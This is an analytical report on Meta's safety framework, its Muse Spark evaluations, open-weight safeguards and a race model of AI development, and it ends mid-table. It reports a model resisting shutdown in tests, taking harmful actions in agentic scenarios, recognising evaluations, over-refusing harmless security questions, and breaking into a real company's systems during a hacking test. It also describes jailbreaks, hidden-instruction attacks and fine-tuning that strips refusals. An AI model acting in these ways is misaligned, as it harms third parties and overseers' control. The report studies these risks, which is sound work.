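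The conditions for release are much less demanding. A system could give unsafe answers to 60% of BioTIER's requests under attack and still pass, though Meta says it may set a stricter requirement for more capable models. A model could also pass if it lied in more than half of MASK's tests, or took harmful actions in half of the Agent Misalignment scenarios. These two limits are lenient partly because the tests put models in contrived situations, and a high rate of bad behaviour there does not mean the same rate in ordinary use. But Meta did not explain why it chose 40% and 50%.

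Even lenient numerical limits are useful because outsiders can compare them with a model's results. Meta made that comparison possible three weeks later.

### What Meta found in Muse Spark

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, twenty days after the model's launch. It runs to more than 150 pages and is far more informative than the few paragraphs on catastrophic risks in the Llama 4 model card. Its most important finding is that Muse Spark probably reached the high-risk level for chemical and biological weapons before Meta added safeguards.

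#### Chemical and biological weapons

Muse Spark substantially outperformed human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Meta also tested it on "bottlenecks", the steps that tend to stop people from acquiring, producing or using a weapon, and compared it with three open models that Meta did not name.

| Score on bottleneck tests | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
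|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Open model A did about as well as Muse Spark overall. Under the old rules, Meta could have argued that Muse Spark added little to what anyone could already download. Meta rated Muse Spark high risk anyway, because it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to one of its threat scenarios. This is the best evidence so far that the new standard changed a decision, although the high rating was also the easier choice. It did not prevent the launch, because Meta planned to run Muse Spark only on its own servers, where it could add filters and monitoring.

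Meta trained Muse Spark to refuse dangerous requests, added a system to block harmful answers, and set up ways to detect people who kept trying or whose requests formed a worrying pattern over time. It then lowered the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". Meta did not fully assess whether the model could help experts create new kinds of biological weapon, the third of its biological outcomes. It considered this less relevant to a consumer assistant without an API and put off the full assessment until a later deployment required it.

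#### Refusals, attacks and honesty

The table shows some of the results for Muse Spark and the three leading models Meta compared it with. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Better score | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER: safe answers | Higher | 98.0 | 75.4 | 95.4 | 59.2 |
| MASK: honesty under pressure | Higher | 89.1 | 90.3 | 83.4 | 44.1 |
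| Agentic Misalignment: harmful actions | Lower | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.4 |
| StrongREJECT: successful jailbreaks by a persistent AI attacker | Lower | 44.6 | 37.6 | 31.7 | 81.7 |
| Cyber misuse: successful jailbreaks | Lower | 9.0 | 59.0 | 31.7 | 32.8 |
| AgentDojo: obeying instructions hidden in a document or web page | Lower | 11.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

Muse Spark easily passed the ordinary BioTIER test, but the comparison with other models favors it. Meta tested its complete assistant, including the filters around the model, but tested the other models through APIs that may lack the protections in those companies' own apps. Because Meta's test included the filters, the 98% result does not predict how Muse Spark's weights would behave alone.

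The filters also blocked harmless questions about cybersecurity. Muse Spark wrongly refused 11% of them, and the fast version of Meta's assistant refused 30%. Defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers, so some of the people Meta turned away were probably trying to protect their systems.

Muse Spark's most troubling result was on Agentic Misalignment, where it took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases, just below Meta's limit of 50%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. Meta published the limit the day before it launched the model, and had presumably already seen this score or one close to it. The timing does not prove that Meta chose the limit to fit the score, and Meta pointed out that its assistant could not yet act independently in the ways the test assumes. But two competitors' models had scored zero, so the limit reflects what Meta's model could pass more than what developers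 could achieve. Meta has since released a coding tool and a personal agent, for which harmful actions matter more.

On launch day, Meta summarised its results as "strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured". In the full report, however, Meta acknowledged that the model was vulnerable to persistent jailbreaks and hidden instructions, and sometimes resisted attempts to shut it down in controlled tests.

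#### A model that often recognises tests

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined Muse Spark for Meta and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen, meaning that the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. If a model behaved well only because it suspected a test, all its other test results would be less reliable.

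Meta followed up and found that 19.8% of Muse Spark's samples from public benchmarks included a suspicion that it was being tested, compared with 2.0% from Meta's private ones, perhaps because its training data included material about the public tests. In 3 of 20 evaluations, Meta found evidence that the suspicion affected the model's behaviour. None of the three concerned dangerous abilities or influenced the decision to launch. Meta also admitted that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make its whole set of results look credible, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out.

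#### Hacking

Meta rated the risk of cyberattacks as moderate or lower. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of CyBench challenges on its first attempt, well below Claude Opus 4.6 at 93.0%, although Claude's figure leaves out three of the forty challenges. On CyScenarioBench, which tests multi-stage attacks, Muse Spark failed all ten scenarios, while GPT-5.4 had solved five of eleven in an earlier version.

CyScenarioBench belongs to Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the company's own evaluation of the model, part of a new collaboration with Meta, and reports that Muse Spark has solid basic knowledge. Both companies therefore had reason to think in the spring that Muse Spark could solve single problems but not carry out a long attack on a realistic target.

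Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a mode that reasons for longer, for which Meta repeated only the most relevant tests. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* followed in July and again runs to more than a hundred pages. Version 2 does not require a new report for every update, and a model with minor changes keeps its predecessor's rating. This saves work for Meta, which releases a new version about once a month, but several minor changes could add up to a major one.

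### The break-in during testing

On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's computer systems during a test, but it did not name the company. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cited people familiar with the matter who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had changed the other company's internal systems.

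Irregular was running the test, a "capture the flag" exercise in which a model has to find hidden text by exploiting weaknesses in a practice system. The model should have had no internet access. A Meta spokesperson told CNN that the cause was "a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company Meta uses", as quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). The spokesperson added that the model had exploited a security flaw much as other companies' models had in earlier incidents. Irregular described the event as a basic configuration error and not an escape from a secure environment, according to Channelwise's *Another day, another rogue AI attack*.

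Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed similar incidents, so the problem was not limited to Meta or to companies that are behind. Meta's disclosure came a day after it launched Muse Code, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

The configuration error explains how the model reached the internet, but not why it went on to attack a real company or why nobody stopped it in time. The model may have mistaken the company's systems for part of the exercise, since its task was to break into something. Even so, an agent that cannot tell a practice target from a real one is dangerous whenever its instructions are unclear. Meta blamed Irregular, but version 2 makes the chief AI officer responsible for the whole evaluation process, including work by outside companies.

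Two days later Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter asking Meta about its containment, its ability to detect abnormal behaviour in real time and how it approves tests with reduced safeguards. Developers have a good reason to run such tests, because they cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to do so. But the version being tested is then the most dangerous one, so its isolation has to be more reliable than anything Meta does for its customers.

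Meta was investigating and planned to publish a fuller account, according to ThreatCluster's *Meta AI Model Breaches Third-Party Systems During Testing* (2026). Version 2 also commits Meta to updating a preparedness report promptly if a major incident changes its assessment of the risk. The break-in shows that Muse Spark 1.1 could do real damage outside a benchmark, and that containment, which Meta had listed as a subject for future research, was already a practical problem. It does not alone show that the model should have been rated high for cyberattacks, because that depends on how well protected the target was and whether its alarms went off.

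### New rules for open weights

Muse Spark was closed when Meta tested it in April, so Meta did not check what would happen if someone retrained it to be dangerous. In its report, Meta said it had assumed "a user without access to model weights". It therefore needed a new assessment when it published the weights of a later version in October.

Meta had set out in version 2 what such an assessment should include. This is the clearest improvement on version 1.1, in which Meta had promised to test safeguards only for models that would stay inside the company.

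- Staff must assume that attackers will fine-tune the model, and test whether its safeguards hold up.
- They must themselves train the model in the dangerous subject, to estimate the most it could do in an attacker's hands.
- They must apply the hacking thresholds to the fine-tuned model as well as the original.
- They must update the preparedness report when a closed model becomes an open one.

These rules are demanding for a model like Muse Spark, which relied partly on filters and monitoring on Meta's own servers. To publish the weights of an equally capable model, Meta would have to show that the remaining safeguards were enough even against someone who could change the model.

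By the time Meta published Muse Spark Open on 15 October, it was using a framework with a different name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta wrote in the release announcement that it had evaluated the model for the most severe risks under this framework, and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It acknowledged that open weights raise their own considerations, which it discusses in *Developing Capable Models Responsibly*. It described its results as "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", almost the same words it had used for Muse Spark in April.

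The announcement contains no safety scores. Meta did not say there how it had rated the model before adding safeguards, or whether the safeguards had survived fine-tuning. It referred readers to the model card for detailed results and said a full evaluation report would be "available soon".

The order of publication matters more here than it did in April. Meta's report on Muse Spark was also late, but Meta could have added a filter or withdrawn the model the same day if a reader had found a serious mistake in the report. People had already downloaded Muse Spark Open by the time anyone could read the full evaluation. Publishing the evaluation first would have delayed the release only briefly, and the model was already two generations behind Meta's best. The model's extra safety training suggests that Meta took the particular risks of open release seriously. Its failure to publish the evidence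 in time is harder to excuse, because apparently only the writing remained.

The open model was also closely related to the one that had broken into a company in the summer. Lambert thinks the open model was Muse Spark 1.2, and the file name of the picture on Meta's announcement supports this, since it contains "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights".

In his August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that laboratories should keep working to reduce the biological and chemical dangers of their models. But he stressed that people had been able to make harmful compounds for decades and had rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because there is little money in it. He thought governments would find it easier to control physical materials than knowledge. If harmful examples began to emerge, he wrote, "then we should adjust our strategy to appropriately mitigate the risk".

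The historical point is fair, and controls on materials would help regardless of which models exist. But waiting for examples works poorly for open weights, because Meta could adjust only its next release. It is also hard to reconcile with Meta's own framework, which covers outcomes because they would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, gives some of Meta's promises legal force. It places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must

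- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year;
- publish any major change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model;
- send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days;
- protect employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

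Much of what Meta added in version 2 closely matches this list, including the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the annual review, the internal-use reports and the protection of whistleblowers. Meta even repeats the law's phrase about a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". The law therefore deserves some of the credit for Meta's greater transparency. Meta went further than the law in some respects, for example by publishing numerical limits and unfavorable results for its model.

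SB 53 does not set a limit on how much risk a company may accept, so Meta could lawfully replace "Stop development" with something weaker as long as it published and justified the change. The law requires companies to report only deaths and injuries from a model that is out of control or from stolen weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their own developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. The break-in of August 2026, as reported, fits none of these categories, so Meta probably did not have to report it to California under SB 53. The law also sets no special conditions for publishing weights.

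The European Union's AI Act goes further. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must test the models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of California's and Meta's, so it can cover models too small to count under the others. Constantin pointed out that publishing the weights does not remove these duties.

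To help companies comply, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to show its compliance in some other way and has not made the signatories' specific promises. These include giving the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each new model with systemic risk and, in most cases, having independent outsiders evaluate the model.

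Meta's practice has since moved closer to the code in several respects. Under the code, developers must always assess the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and version 2 covers most of these. They must also assess harmful manipulation, the use of AI to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, which Meta does not include among its catastrophic risks. This omission is significant because Meta's assistant reaches people through Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

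## Which precautions still work once the weights are public?

Publishing a model's weights disables most of the precautions that protect a closed model. Filters, monitoring, account bans, patches and withdrawal all require the developer to control the computers that run the model. The precautions that still work are ones the developer takes before release, most importantly leaving dangerous material out of the training data and testing how dangerous the model could become once someone else has altered it. Meta promised in April 2026 to run such tests before open releases. If it keeps that promise, its release decisions should depend mainly on what a model can do, and much less on how often it refuses harmful requests.

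| Precaution | After open release | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | Largely survives | The model never learned the material, and teaching it takes data and expertise |
| Testing before release | Survives if it covers altered versions | The developer can still decide not to publish |
| Trained refusals | Survive only in unaltered copies | They are part of the weights, which anyone can change |
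| Input and output filters | Become optional | They are separate programs, and whoever runs the model can leave them out |
| Usage monitoring | Ends, except at hosting companies | The developer cannot see what people run on their own computers |
| Account bans | End, except at hosting companies | Nobody needs an account to run a downloaded copy |
| Patches | Become optional | The developer can publish a corrected version, but the old one still works |
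| Withdrawal | Stops only some new downloads | Existing copies remain, and their owners can share them |

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Training a model to refuse a question usually leaves the answer in its weights. If the subject was never in the training data, anyone who wants the model's help with it must first teach the model that subject.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how long a model stays ignorant of material filtered out of its training data. The researchers, mostly from EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some using all the data and others using a filtered version. To avoid handling truly dangerous information, they measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that are related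 to biological threats but fairly harmless in themselves.

The filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for words from a list of suspicious terms. The team had made the list by running Llama 3.3 70B over 24,453 biology documents. About 92% of the main training documents passed at this stage.
2. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the rest and let the harmless ones back in.

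In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and removed everything the word list had caught. Even the full filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two versions of the test, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The team then tried to teach them the missing biology, using up to 10,000 training steps (rounds of adjustment to the weights) and about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not give them the missing knowledge either, but the same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous subjects.

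Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt, and the filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, but none of the defences held when O'Brien and colleagues combined supplied passages with retraining. They point out that people who can find such a passage could also read it themselves, so the model may add little. That is truer of a single fact than of a long technical literature, which a model could search and explain to a beginner.

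Filtering training data also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise documents to learn a laboratory technique, but can learn rudeness or obedience from almost any text.

The experiment used small models and multiple-choice questions, which are a weak guide to whether someone could build a weapon. Always picking the longest answer on the original WMDP-Bio scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team had to remove many questions to make the test fair.

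O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think getting good training text may be a bigger obstacle. WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

OpenAI had less success with filtering. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, it reused an existing filter for hazardous text and roughly halved the data from several biology collections. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not reduced in this way. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the two did about equally well on biology after OpenAI removed their refusals. One possible reason is that half of a large collection is still enough to learn from,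 whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the subject altogether.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that filtering harmful content can work, depending on how developers do it, but that they publish too little for anyone to compare methods. O'Brien and colleagues list Meta among developers that have mentioned such filtering without explaining what they removed, how much, or how well it worked.

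Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model also makes it less useful, because doctors and defenders need some of the same knowledge as attackers. The overlap is greatest in computer security, where fixing a flaw requires understanding how someone would exploit it. Nobody has yet shown that filtering can separate the knowledge defenders need from the knowledge attackers need.

### Making refusals last

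Anyone who has the weights can remove trained refusals by training the model further. After OpenAI tried this on gpt-oss, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its scores on general benchmarks. Thousands of open text models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation, according to *Open Technical Problems*.

People can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. *TamperBench* (2026), a collection of tests for altered models, cites evidence that harmless fine-tuning can make safeguards unreliable. A hospital or bank that adapts a model to its own documents may therefore weaken its safeguards without knowing it. This matters for Muse Spark Open because Meta expects people to retrain it. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post from PyTorch, the programming framework that many AI developers use, announced support for two kinds of further training on the day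 of release. The title identifies the published version as 1.2.

Researchers have tried to build tamper-resistant safeguards, which keep the weights useful for most purposes but make them hard to retrain for harmful ones. Their methods include removing parts of the network, adding noise to its internal signals and simulating attacks during training. Developers of these defences often report that they withstand thousands of harmful examples. *Open Technical Problems* reports that when other researchers attack them, the best last for several hundred training steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

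Newer work has not changed the situation much. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) reports that defences against fine-tuning remain vulnerable to simple attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) proposes to strengthen models by scaling up the attacks simulated during training. This is sensible, since earlier defences simulated only a narrow range of attacks. But so many defences have failed when outsiders tested them that a new one deserves little trust until it has withstood the same testing.

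O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model false information about dangerous biology so that its answers would be useless. They had another AI model rewrite thousands of documents to include errors. Training on these documents worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the real questions. The team suspects the biology-like text helped the models guess.

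No safeguard inside the weights can withstand unlimited retraining, so the realistic aim is to make harmful retraining slow and expensive. Ordinary refusals still have some value even if retraining is easy, because most people never retrain a model, and those who use an unaltered copy get its original refusals. These are more likely to deter an impulsive teenager than an organised group.

### Testing the most dangerous version

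Since a developer cannot control what others do to an open model, it can modify the model for harmful uses itself before release and test the result. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025. It assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build an equally good one from scratch. It then trained unreleased versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

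The biology results show how much a test of the released model can miss. On a test that asks for written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the strengthened version scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. The strengthened version still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as OpenAI's closed o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

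The model's hacking ability improved very little. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help, and most of its failures came from poor planning and clumsy use of tools. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI estimated that the strengthened model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but would probably be noticed when attacking a live system.

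OpenAI asked whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to the company's "High" danger level, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Its internal safety advisers concluded that even the strengthened model did not reach "High", according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

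This is the best published example of such a test, but it only estimates the worst case. OpenAI acknowledged that its training data was small, that its supporting software was simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the biology text OpenAI had filtered out. It did not strengthen the Chinese models in the same way, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. The estimate can also become outdated, because weights that are harmless with current tools may do more with better software, and by then the developer can't reconsider the release. The test lowers risk only if the developer is willing to cancel or change the release when the result is bad.

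Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. *Open Technical Problems* examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, none of them Meta's. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, and only gpt-oss came with tests of deliberately altered versions. None mentioned training to resist tampering or releasing the model in stages. Developers may have taken precautions they did not document, but outsiders cannot rely on precautions they don't know about.

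#### Releasing in stages

A developer can also offer a model through an API first, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights later. Meta did something similar with Muse Spark 1.2, which people could use in its products for more than two months before they could download it. Such a trial can reveal unexpected uses and new ways to get past refusals while the developer can still respond. It reveals less about the effects of retraining, unless customers can fine-tune the model through the API.

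Intermediate forms of release exist mainly in research papers. A developer could keep some of the model's layers on its own servers, although attackers might reconstruct the missing part. It could tie the model to special hardware, which few people own. It could also encrypt the weights in a way that still lets the model run, but *Open Technical Problems* puts the practical limit at tens of millions of parameters, and Muse Spark Open has 816 billion.

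### After the download

Meta offers filters to run alongside its open models. A company building a product has good reason to install them, but an attacker will leave them out.

Monitoring and bans still work to some extent, because many people never run large models themselves. Meta named seven companies that offer Muse Spark Open through their own APIs. Each can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, much as Meta does with its closed models. But each controls only its own customers, and a person banned by one can move to another or rent a server. These precautions also depend on seven separate companies choosing to apply them, and none can see a pattern of requests spread across them all.

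Researchers are looking for other ways to trace open models. They can compare the weights of two models to see whether one descends from the other, or hide an identifying mark in the weights before release. Existing marks often become undetectable after ordinary changes such as fine-tuning or compression. Even a perfect mark would help investigators only after someone had misused the model. Tracing is already needed for image models, because modified open models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to *Open Technical Problems*.

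A developer can fully withdraw a faulty model only while it controls every copy. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

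Muse Spark Open has spread in the same way. Meta put the weights on four download services, and other people then made their own copies. The software company Unsloth, for example, hosts a converted version under its own name on Hugging Face, with a compressed variant for local use (Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*). If Meta found a serious fault and deleted its files, Unsloth's would remain. Hugging Face could remove both, but not the copies on people's computers.

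A developer can keep every precaution in the table only by keeping the weights private. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta intends to keep the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, and that Alexandr Wang cited security and performance. Security is a sound reason to do so, whether or not it was the main one.

### What open weights add to safety

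Open release also allows some safety work that a closed model prevents or hinders. Meta makes this argument itself, writing that releasing weights is part of how safety work "advances across the field". Good evidence supports the argument, though it is more about research and tools than harm prevented.

The first benefit of public weights is independent inspection. People who have the weights can examine the model's internal calculations as well as its answers, and look for dangers that the developer missed. In a paper cited by *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Nina Panickssery and colleagues adjusted Llama 2's internal signals and changed tendencies such as telling users what they want to hear. An ordinary API does not allow that experiment. DeepSeek's release of R1 gave researchers similar access to a model close to the frontier.

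Open weights also make research easier to repeat. O'Brien and colleagues named the exact version of Llama that produced their list of suspicious terms, so another team can download it and check the list. They published their own models too, so that others could attack them. OpenAI kept its strengthened versions of gpt-oss private, but anyone with enough money and skill can start from the public weights and test whether OpenAI's estimate was too low.

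Researchers who have access to the weights do not always have permission to study them. According to *Open Technical Problems*, some major open developers have licence terms or technical obstacles that discourage good-faith safety testing, and they do not consistently promise researchers protection from legal action.

Public weights have practical benefits for defenders. A security team can run an open model on its own computers without sending another company details of the weaknesses in its systems. It can also remove refusals that interfere with its work and avoid filters like Muse Spark's, which blocked some harmless security questions.

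In version 2 of its safety framework, Meta lists several projects for defenders, some with Llama in their names:

- LlamaFirewall checks the text that goes into an AI agent, and the agent's reasoning, for signs that hidden instructions have taken it over.
- The Llama Defenders programme gives selected organisations access to security tools.
- AutoPatchBench measures how well AI systems repair security flaws.
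- CyberSOCEval, whose data the security company CrowdStrike hosts, tests models on the work of security analysts.

OpenAI has published a comparable tool, gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that sorts content according to a policy the user supplies. OpenAI advised against using it as a chatbot but tested its safety in that role anyway, because people with the weights could ignore the advice. Every open developer could usefully test its models in the uses it advises against.

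These projects are useful, but developers can release most of them without publishing their most capable models. Meta could release LlamaFirewall and the two benchmarks while keeping every Muse model closed. The argument for publishing a powerful model's weights depends more on letting outsiders inspect the model and study how it works, and on helping defenders who need to run one privately. Developers can partly meet those defenders' needs by giving trusted security teams early or less restricted access, which Meta says it will consider for models with dangerous hacking skills.

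### What Meta's promise requires

In version 2 of its safety framework, Meta promised to assume that attackers would retrain an open model. It also promised to estimate the danger before release by making the model more capable, much as OpenAI had done.

Most of the safeguards that Meta names in the same document would not stop these people. For chemical and biological risks, its examples are training the model to refuse and using systems that block dangerous answers. For hacking, they include limits on use, identity checks, logs and monitoring for abuse. Meta adds that a model that reaches one of its danger thresholds needs safeguards "throughout the model lifecycle", but it cannot ensure this for a copy on somebody else's computer.

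A refusal rate is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model's weights. Suppose a developer requires a model to refuse at least 80% of dangerous requests, roughly Meta's own pass mark for biology, and tests three models. It also tests each model's knowledge after its refusals are removed, using multiple-choice questions on which guessing would score 25%.

| Invented figures | Model A | Model B | Model C |
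|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused, as released | 95% | 95% | 60% |
| Passes the 80% mark | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dangerous requests refused after retraining | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Score on dangerous knowledge after retraining | 80% | 30% | 30% |

A and B get the same result under the pass mark, although A would be far more useful to an attacker. C fails, although it has no more knowledge than B. If the developer applied the mark to the retrained models instead, all three would fail, and so would probably every existing open model. The decision should rest on the last row.

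A high refusal rate, such as the 98% that Fortune called impressive in Muse Spark, is still some evidence of how a model treats ordinary users, and of how a closed assistant behaves, since nobody outside the company can retrain it.

Meta's rules make sense for open models if Meta bases the risk rating on the strengthened version of the model. If that version poses only a moderate risk, Meta can publish the weights without relying on the model to refuse harmful requests. If it poses a high risk, Meta needs safeguards that survive retraining, and research so far suggests that nobody has dependable ones.

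The original Muse Spark would have had difficulty passing this test, because Meta relied on protections in its own assistant to reduce chemical and biological risk. Meta relied on the same protections for the mode that reasons for longer, according to its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*. Muse Spark Open comes from a later version and has none of those protections once someone downloads it.

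Meta says that the open model met its thresholds after extra safety training. Other researchers have repeatedly undone that kind of training when it is applied to a finished model. So Meta must have found that even the strengthened model was less dangerous than its predecessor, developed refusals that last much longer than anyone else's, or interpreted its own rule loosely. Results for the strengthened version would show which explanation is right.

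## Is open release a way of cutting corners on safety?

Cutting corners means skipping an available precaution that would have lowered expected harm, in order to save time or money. Keeping a model's weights private is a precaution, so every open release skips at least one. But an open release cuts corners only if keeping the weights private would have lowered expected harm overall, which Zuckerberg disputes, and if the developer published them to save time or money. Meta came closest when it released Muse Spark Open before publishing the model's full safety evaluation, though it has not explained why it chose that order.

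### The race model

The argument that competition makes developers careless has a standard mathematical version. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has five quantities:

- n, the number of teams;
- c, a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ;
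- μ, which sets how much capability matters compared with taking risks;
- s, a team's safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety);
- e, the enmity between teams, from 0 (they don't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

A team with capability c and safety s scores c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6 scores 0.3, so it loses to a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.4. The less capable team wins because it is less careful, and this raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 70%.

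Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. A team that cuts safety slightly is more likely to win, but its AI is also more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by changing only its own, and found that it depends on what the teams know.

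| What each team knows | Safety level in equilibrium (at most 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | μ / (en) |
| Only its own capability, x | x / (en − e + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ / e for the leading team, where Δ is its lead over the next |

When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams choose less safety. With two teams and e = 1, a team with capability 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and a team with capability 0.4 chooses 0.2. A weak team rarely wins, so it seldom suffers from the extra danger, while each cut to safety improves its chance of winning. This is the usual worry about trailing developers, but the most capable team still wins in this equilibrium, and only the winner's safety counts. A weak team's low safety therefore matters only when its rivals are even weaker.

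When every team's capability is public, a trailing team adds danger by pressuring the leader. If the leader is too careful, the second team will prefer to take more risk and try to win itself. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.6, but one that is 0.2 ahead can choose only 0.2. Zuckerberg reasoned similarly about countries in his August 2026 essay. If American developers are more than a few months ahead, he wrote, "taking more time to mitigate new risks may lead to safer solutions", but in other cases a month's delay could lose the lead and make things worse.

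Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for the overall chance of disaster, which give these results for four cases:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

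Disaster becomes less likely when capability matters more and when the teams are less hostile. Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because the winner of a larger field is then less likely to be weak.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues modelled an AI race and found, surprisingly, that it is safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. They thought real developers were then close to this situation, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers can now compare themselves on public rankings, so today's race is closer to the case in which everyone's capabilities are known.

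### Publishing weights during the race

In the race model, a team in third place does no damage, because the race ends when the winner builds its AI. In reality, trailing developers release their models too, and an open model from the third-best developer can help a criminal no matter who is in the lead.

The model also gives each AI a single safety level. A closed developer can raise that level after release by adding a filter, and can withdraw the AI if the filter fails. An open developer sets the level once for all users, and any of them can lower it by retraining the AI. O'Brien and colleagues found that the longest-lasting protection came from filtering harmful material out of the training data, so that the AI never learned it.

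Publishing a model's weights also gives other teams its capabilities. Suppose the leading team is 0.6 ahead of the second, and a third team publishes a model that helps the second team catch up.

| Invented figures | Leader's margin (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
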